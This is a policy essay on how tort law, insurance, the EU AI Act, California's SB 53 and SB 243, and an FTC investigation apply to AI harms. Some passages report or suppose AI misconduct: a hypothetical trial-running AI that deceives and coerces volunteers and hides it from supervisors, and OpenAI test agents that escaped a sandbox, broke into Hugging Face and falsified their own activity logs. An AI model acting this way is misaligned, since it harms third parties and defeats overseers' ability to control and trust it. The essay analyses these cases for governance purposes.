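In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil accepts that no court can collect a trillion dollars from a bankrupt company. He would instead make developers pay when a smaller accident shows that they had risked a much larger one.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug harms 100 of these people, at $100,000 each, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that using this system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would give each victim another $20 million in punitive damages, a total of $2 billion.

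For the $50 billion firm, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. If it has a near miss about once in ten years and pays $10 billion each time, it pays $1 billion a year on average. Halving the danger would halve that average and save the firm $500 million a year, so the $200 million precaution is worth buying. If near misses come only once a century, each award would have to be $100 billion, and the firm is judgment-proof again.

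Weil concedes that the idea fails if catastrophes are unlikely to come with warnings. A discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* raises the related problem that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. The suggested solution is to base the award on how far preventing the small accident would also have prevented the catastrophe, which a jury would find hard to estimate.

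The law is also an obstacle. American courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and Weil admits that victims of AI could seldom prove either. The punitive damages in his example are 200 times the compensation, but the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. A legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not remove the constitutional limit on the size of awards.

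The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. If it chose 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on some estimate of the danger, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair point about regulators who set rules years in advance. But an official who orders a safety test only has to decide whether the danger justifies the cost of the test, which is a much easier judgement.

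Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model if it could neither persuade an insurer that the model was safe nor raise enough money to insure itself. He still supported the insurance requirement, along with strict liability and punitive damages, in a talk that Harvard College (2026) listed for February.

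Whether insurance makes companies safer depends on what insurers can check. If an insurer can check that a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, it can charge less for plants that have one. If it cannot tell how well the plant trains its operators, the owner has less reason to train them well, because the insurer will pay for the accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds the same difference when insurance is compulsory. An AI insurer could probably verify that a shutdown switch exists, but would find it harder to verify that tired engineers read the alerts.

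Insurers also have limited money. Weil writes in Noema that an AI system that killed a million people would "blow through any plausible insurance policy". Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about American liability law left vaccine makers, aircraft makers and even day care providers unable to afford insurance, or sometimes to get it at all. Under Weil's rule, a similar insurance crisis could stop companies from releasing useful models as well as dangerous ones.

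Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about how much a better liability system could do. Weil favours strict liability because negligence liability only pushes companies to adopt known precautions, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Ramakrishnan thinks that no liability rule can remove developers' incentive to avoid looking for danger, and he wants the law to require them to investigate and reduce their risks under independent supervision. He argued in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2024 that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, was the best way to regulate AI, but he has since changed his mind, explaining that "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging".

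### Harm across borders

A computer worm that escapes from a test in one country can damage machines in a hundred others. Courts can often hear claims from people injured on their own territory. The EU's new product liability rules come closest to solving the problem, because they let a victim sue the importer or the maker's European representative when the maker is abroad. But a model that someone downloads for free from a foreign website may have no importer or European representative.

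Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability* that a victim who wins a case may still be unable to collect from a developer with few assets in the victim's country. Strict liability in one country could also encourage developers to move elsewhere. Governments are often immune from lawsuits, so liability would do little if they took over the leading laboratories. Weil suggests a treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforce one another's judgments, but he doubts it is feasible.

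van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, add that lawsuits become impractical when the harm affects many people in many places. If a worm costs each of a million people $50, few of them will hire a lawyer, and courts in different countries may reach different conclusions about the same software.

When several companies are involved, victims have a reason to sue whichever one they can reach. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. An American harmed by Manus would find Anthropic by far the easiest to sue, even if Anthropic had contributed least to the harm.

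This gap is a weak reason to prefer frontier oversight to ordinary regulation, because a country's duty to test models also applies only within that country's borders. Either approach would require countries to cooperate.

### Whether the gaps need a new species

A legislator could understand all of this while thinking of AI as a machine. Shavell used a power company as his example when he described the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Governments have also long required industries to prove safety in advance, even when nobody regards their products as alive.

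Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company normally tests it on animals and then in three phases of human trials. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether the drug is safe and effective. It can also block the trials, so its oversight begins years before any sale. Congress introduced the safety review in 1938, after a poisonous liquid medicine killed more than 100 people.

The maker of a new airliner must show that any failure likely to destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which usually means about one in a billion per hour of flight. A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor needs a licence, and its application must analyse accidents that have never happened. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must also carry insurance, and the law limits what they owe beyond it.

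Regulation in these industries already addresses several of the gaps. Regulators examine a drug before anyone buys it and a reactor before it can cause more damage than its owner can pay for. *Catastrophic Liability (2025)* draws on nuclear power, aviation software and health care to argue that AI developers should document how they manage risks. It also argues that voluntary safety standards already carry some legal force, because American courts consider what a reasonable company would do when deciding whether a company was negligent.

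Weil identifies a weakness in this comparison when he rejects Price-Anderson as a model for AI. Engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so a regulator could not write rules that guarantee safety. A drug trial also tests a drug for a single stated purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. An AI licensing agency might therefore approve dangerous models or refuse nearly everything. This is a serious objection to copying the FDA, but describing AI as a species would not improve the tests.

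California's SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models both include duties to prevent loss of control. These duties make sense only if an AI system, unlike an aircraft or a drug, can pursue a goal by steps that nobody chose, and perhaps get around people who try to stop it.

That is a claim about agency, and it is much weaker than the claim that AI is a new species. The boat that kept circling in Jack Clark's example pursued a goal in a way its makers had not intended, though it was just a few lines of moving pixels. A system can evade a safeguard without being alive, having feelings or owning property. Officials can also check the claim about agency against incidents such as the break-in of 2026, while no incident would settle whether AI belongs to a new species.

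Treating AI as an agent does not have to protect the company behind it either. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts treat it as a malfunction when a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further proof that the developer was careless. The rule would use the comparison with a person to make companies easier to sue, the opposite of what Brookings feared.

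### What moves people to act

Defenders can still argue that officials and voters will not close these gaps unless something frightens them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested part of this argument on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

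Jobs came first, with children close behind. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups of the public. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth out of six. The messages about children were the most consistent, performing well however the researchers worded them.

Trippenbach and colleagues have no obvious motive to play down extinction. They say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they want policies against catastrophic risks. They suggest that most people avoid reminders of death and struggle to relate an AI takeover to their own lives, but they did not test these explanations.

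The method shows only which messages people preferred. Every question made participants reject one of four messages, so a message could come last and still persuade some people to act. Nobody had to sign a real petition. The study also tested only three messages about extinction, and one bad message can distort the result for a whole theme. Mental health, for example, scored poorly largely because of a single line about an AI therapist. The study compared kinds of harm rather than descriptions of AI as a species or a product, so it is only indirect evidence about the species framing. The experiments by Pauketat and colleagues came closer to testing that framing, and there too a more threatening description of AI did not change people's policy preferences.

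The defenders' best evidence comes from 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of warnings about extinction had produced no mass mobilisation. Less than a year later, warnings from Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger alarmed the public and spurred Senator Sanders to act. Similar concern had already helped to produce Britain's taskforce on frontier models. Warnings about extinction can evidently move politicians and committed campaigners, even if most voters respond more to jobs and children. But these people were reacting to insiders' predictions of extinction, and these episodes don't show that they would have done less if the insiders had called AI a machine.

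Stories about ordinary harm can also increase interest in regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 statement on extinction and the Bletchley summit. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported Adam Raine's suicide and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI. Searches are a crude measure of what people want, but the timing suggests that news of one death raised public interest in regulation more than years of warnings about human extinction.

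Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigners can use such concern to win safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would also help against catastrophic risks. They admit that legislators might instead settle for age limits on chatbots.

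## Laws and investigations that combine both kinds of oversight

The European Parliament voted for new product liability rules on 12 March 2024. The next day it voted for the AI Act, which includes duties for developers of the most powerful models. In 2025 California's legislature passed one law on frontier developers and another on companion chatbots in the same session. In October 2026 the FTC used its consumer protection powers to investigate safety incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI, after AI agents had escaped from tests. If the two kinds of oversight compete for staff, money or political support, we should see that competition in these three cases. But both kinds survived in all three, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often one displaces the other.

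### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and modelled much of it on safety laws for products such as toys and lifts. Under its rules for high-risk systems, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must assess the risks, check its data for bias, keep logs and let a person override the results. The company then declares that the software meets the requirements and gives it the CE mark, as a toy maker would. National authorities enforce these duties. They can step in when a company sells a system for a listed use without meeting the requirements, or when a serious incident suggests a fault. They can order the company to fix or withdraw the system, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The EU has delayed most of these duties until December 2027.

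Lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Developers must document these models and adopt a copyright policy. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, partly by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission enforces all these duties through its AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order a developer to withdraw one, and impose fines up to the same ceiling.

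The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person seek money in a national court, which none of the measures above does. It expressly covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

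A court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Suppose an AI system controls the doors of a lift and injures a passenger. If the maker skipped testing that the AI Act requires, the passenger has much less to prove. An official's work under the AI Act can therefore help a victim bring a claim under product liability law. Courts have not yet decided whether the duties on general-purpose models count as such safety rules.

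Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023 and on the directive six days later. Parliament approved the directive by 543 votes to 6 and the Act by 523 to 46. Parliament had 705 seats, so at least 361 members (543 + 523 − 705), a majority, voted for both and evidently did not regard them as rivals.

The negotiators did spend time on the duties for models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for the models behind chatbots and proposed codes of conduct instead, and the talks nearly collapsed. The negotiators might otherwise have spent some of that time on software used in hiring or lending. But the other major dispute was over police use of facial recognition, which is a present harm, and the duties for high-risk systems still reached the final text.

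Some strong critics of warnings that AI could cause human extinction also wanted rules for general-purpose models. In April 2023, Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, urged the EU not to exempt these models from regulation. They were worried about present harms such as bias, so people can support legal duties for developers of large models without believing in digital minds.

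The two kinds of oversight more plausibly compete for staff than for votes. The AI Office supervises the largest models and also works on guidance for high-risk systems. The directive doesn't draw on the office's staff, because injured people and their lawyers bring the cases without a regulator.

### California's two laws

California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis given to legislators before the final votes. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion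 in damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger, they must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, by default every three months. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would be $1.5 billion.

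Senate Bill 243 covers companion chatbots, which it defines partly by their humanlike features and their ability to sustain a relationship with the user. Operators must tell users they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and for referring people at risk to crisis services. When they know a user is a minor, they must tell the user to take a break and remind them that the chatbot is not human at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

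Both laws respond to humanlike qualities of AI without describing it as a kind of being. Under SB 243, a chatbot's resemblance to a person is a reason to regulate its operator, and under SB 53, a model's ability to evade control is a reason to regulate its developer. The committee's analysis told legislators that AI "is not fundamentally different from other computer functions". A few pages later, it compared the loss of control to the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", which carries water until it floods the workshop. The analysis recommended attention to both points.

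Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the frontier AI bill, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243 two weeks later. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws that California enacted that year, so SB 53 did not keep the legislature from passing other AI laws.

Frontier AI does not explain either of two vetoes that a critic could cite as evidence of crowding out. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. He thought it might amount to a ban on minors using companion chatbots at all. He also vetoed a bill limiting the use of software to discipline and fire workers. If any law made the stricter chatbot bill easier to veto, it was probably SB 243, since Newsom could say he had already done something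 for children.

Legislators weakened both bills before they reached the governor. They dropped independent audits from SB 53, cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed the incidents that developers must report. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, withdrew its support for SB 243 after late amendments. These are signs of conflict between legislators and companies, which affected both bills in much the same way.

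Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Such limited checking probably requires few staff, so it is less likely to crowd out ordinary regulation, but it also makes the law less useful.

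Staffing could change as the state does more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen co-authors, recommends a stronger system for evaluating models and argues that SB 53's main value is the evidence it will produce for later laws. One co-author, Michael Chen, has since moved from the University of Oxford to the Office of Emergency Services. In his case, at least, the state's expertise came from outside the agencies that protect consumers.

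Both kinds of oversight rely on the same attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53 as well as general consumer law, and the same Assembly committee on privacy and consumer protection, which handles both kinds of bills. On 10 August 2026, in the last month of the legislative session, state officials appeared at a privacy and consumer protection hearing about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Legislators could not spend those hours on lending software or misleading advertisements. But they were reacting to a real break-in, and they would have had good reason to hold the hearing even if everyone in Sacramento had seen the agents as faulty software.

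### The FTC's investigation

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). The orders were for a study, but the agency can use what it learns to open or support investigations (Claims Journal, 2025). FTC commissioner Mark Meador said in a statement reproduced by Techyes that "these chatbots are products like any other".

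By the following summer the FTC had opened a very different investigation into AI companies. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in that July. On 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work much like subpoenas. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that each demand was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) quotes the agency confirming that it was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law.

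The FTC can investigate a company it suspects of treating consumers unfairly or deceptively. If the company ignores a demand for information, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. Any order that followed the investigation could require outside audits for many years, as the FTC's orders on data security often do.

The FTC could bring an ordinary deception case if a company advertised its models as secure while its own records showed repeated escapes, which would help explain the request for marketing materials. An unfairness case would be harder because the agency has to show substantial injury to consumers, and the victim of the July break-in was a company. The FTC has long used its unfairness power against businesses with weak data security, and a federal appeals court upheld this in 2015 in a case against the hotel group Wyndham. But Wyndham had exposed its own customers' details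 to hackers, while a developer whose test agent attacks a stranger's servers may have harmed none of its customers.

The investigation could still affect how companies build their models. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that day that Anthropic had warned investors the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to model design. Few rules written specifically for frontier AI have given a developer reason to issue a similar warning.

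The timing of the FTC's consumer protection subpoenas also fits poorly with the claim that grand language discourages ordinary enforcement. On 29 September President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new term doesn't quite describe a species, but it is much further from describing a product than the old one. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, became a leader of the new task force a few days after the order. His agency sent the subpoenas fifteen days after the order.

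The task force had no budget and no authority from Congress. The one-page safety accord that several AI companies had signed at the White House set no penalties or timetable. Some of the government's firmest legal powers over the companies that autumn therefore came from consumer law.

Critics seldom discuss one form of crowding out, in which both kinds of oversight compete for the same staff. The FTC had roughly 1,200 employees in 2025 to police fraud and deception across most of the economy. Its lawyers have less time for false advertising and the study of children's chatbots if they are also reading about escaped AI agents. No public record shows that the agency reassigned anyone in this way. If it did, part of the reason would be that Congress has not assigned another agency to regulate frontier developers. A separate frontier regulator could free some of the FTC's time.

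There is also friction between the two kinds of oversight. Walker reports that Ferguson, the head of the main federal consumer agency, accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat" that would keep smaller competitors out. Ferguson is thus using his existing powers while distrusting calls for new ones. Stan points out that Ferguson is also investigating two of the companies his task force is supposed to coordinate with. The investigation extends to METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous behaviour and had examined OpenAI's incident. If outside testers conclude that examining a developer exposes them to a federal investigation, some may stop, which would weaken frontier oversight.

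Anthropic told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The company has a motive for saying so, but it was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, and an agency with broad discretion can use that discretion against a company the president dislikes.

### An injured teenager and a runaway agent

In one invented case, a 15-year-old wrestler asks a companion chatbot how to make his weight class. The chatbot tells him to stop drinking water for two days, and he ends up in hospital with damaged kidneys. In a second invented case, an AI agent that a developer is testing breaks into a payroll company's servers. Nobody is hurt, but the payroll company spends $2 million on repairs.

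| Rule | The injured teenager | The break-in |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | No, since general companion chatbots are not a listed use | No, since the agent was not on sale for a listed use |
| EU duties for models with systemic risk | Perhaps a report to the AI Office | Probably, if the model is already on the market; doubtful before release |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, if the chatbot was defective | No, since only people can claim |
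| California's SB 53 | No, since one injury is far below the threshold | Only if the developer broke its published framework, made misleading statements or had to report the incident |
| California's SB 243 | Partly | No |
| FTC | Yes, for unfair or deceptive practices | Perhaps, mainly for misleading claims about safety |

The directive offers the teenager the most, but the company has a defence. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the fault lay in the information and not in the physical newspaper. The new directive also excludes information. A chatbot company would argue that its advice is information too,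 and the family would reply that the software generated the advice and lacked a safeguard that any user could expect. The family has the better argument, because the chatbot, unlike a newspaper, composed its answer for a boy who had just given his age, but they may have to wait for a court to agree.

SB 243 would help him less than its subject suggests. He wasn't suicidal, and a diet probably doesn't count as self-harm, so the crisis protocol might not apply. If the operator knew his age and failed to send the three-hour reminders, he could sue, but he would have to show that the missing reminders led to his injury. His family would probably do better with an ordinary product liability claim, like those other families have brought against chatbot companies.

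The EU's frontier duties might cover even this one injury, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to a person's health. The developer of the underlying model could have to report the injury to officials, but the boy would get nothing from the report.

The payroll company is in a worse position. The directive excludes companies as claimants, and it wouldn't cover a model that nobody had put on the market. The AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a code of practice under which developers should report serious cyberattacks involving their models, but signing was voluntary.

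At the August hearing, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, Mission Local reported. The law mainly requires reports of deaths, injuries or catastrophes, and none had occurred.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that SB 53 excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The committee's summary of the law describes a narrower exclusion. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception happens in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test measured hacking skill. According to Mission Local, the agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs, which the test was not designed to elicit.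 The state could perhaps have argued that OpenAI had to report the falsification, though it would still have had to prove the greater risk.

SB 53 might also reach the payroll case through a large developer's framework, which has to cover the risks from models the developer uses internally. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow its framework, but the penalty would go to the state. The payroll company would still have to pay for its repairs or sue for negligence.

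Criminal law isn't much help either. An analyst at the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's models did, it would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking. But the Act generally requires intent, and the developer in the invented case never meant its agent to leave the test.

Lawyers have responded by extending ordinary law to AI. Walker reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging an unfair business practice. Florida's attorney general sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI and cited news that companies were investigating tens of thousands of possible security incidents. In June, a group of states had begun investigating OpenAI over possible harm to users (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). By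 October, Curi reports, state attorneys general were suing the company for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. In Florida, at least, alarm about runaway agents gave the state more material for its case against OpenAI.

### Who backed both

One of SB 53's three sponsoring organisations, Encode, began in 2020 as a student campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores, and it later took up catastrophic risk. Another, Economic Security California Action, campaigns mainly on economic fairness. The committee's analysis lists labour and civil society groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic among the bill's supporters.

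Individual legislators also worked on both kinds of oversight. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, wrote the stricter chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed, and in August 2026 she complained that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York Assemblyman Alex Bores wrote his state's frontier safety law. He had also introduced a bill in January 2025, much like Colorado's original law, against discrimination by automated decision systems.

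Their opponents overlapped as well. TechNet, a trade association, and the California Chamber of Commerce lobbied against SB 243 and opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Newsom vetoed a strong frontier bill and a strong chatbot bill, and signed a weaker version of each. A bill's cost to companies predicts his decisions better than whether it concerned catastrophe or consumers.

Companies can change their position on regulation after an embarrassing incident. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). By then New York and Illinois had also passed laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as combining transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so a large developer that already complied in California had less to lose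 from stricter rules there.

The coalition has limits. Two California Democrats in Congress, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the earlier frontier bill, SB 1047. Khanna still wants frontier oversight, but from a federal institute. Bender and Hanna criticised Senator Sanders in May for hosting a panel on extinction, although he shares much of their hostility to AI companies.

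Campaign money in the November 2026 elections was similarly split between supporters and opponents of regulation in general. Leading the Future, the campaign group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Public First Action, a rival group that received $20 million from Anthropic, supported Senator Marsha Blackburn, a sponsor of a federal bill on children's online safety, and Senator Pete Ricketts, who favours tighter controls on chip exports. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in the House. Mission Local reports that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies regulated by his legislation, supported him with hundreds of thousands of dollars.

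The candidates mostly talked about ordinary harms. The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The AI policy newsletter Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few races outside some local contests, but that pro-safety campaign groups did well and industry groups did poorly. It also thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though Trump would have to sign it. Groups that care about catastrophic risk thus helped elect people who ran on present harms. If those members of Congress spend their first months on frontier models, voters who wanted safer chatbots for their children will have good reason to complain.
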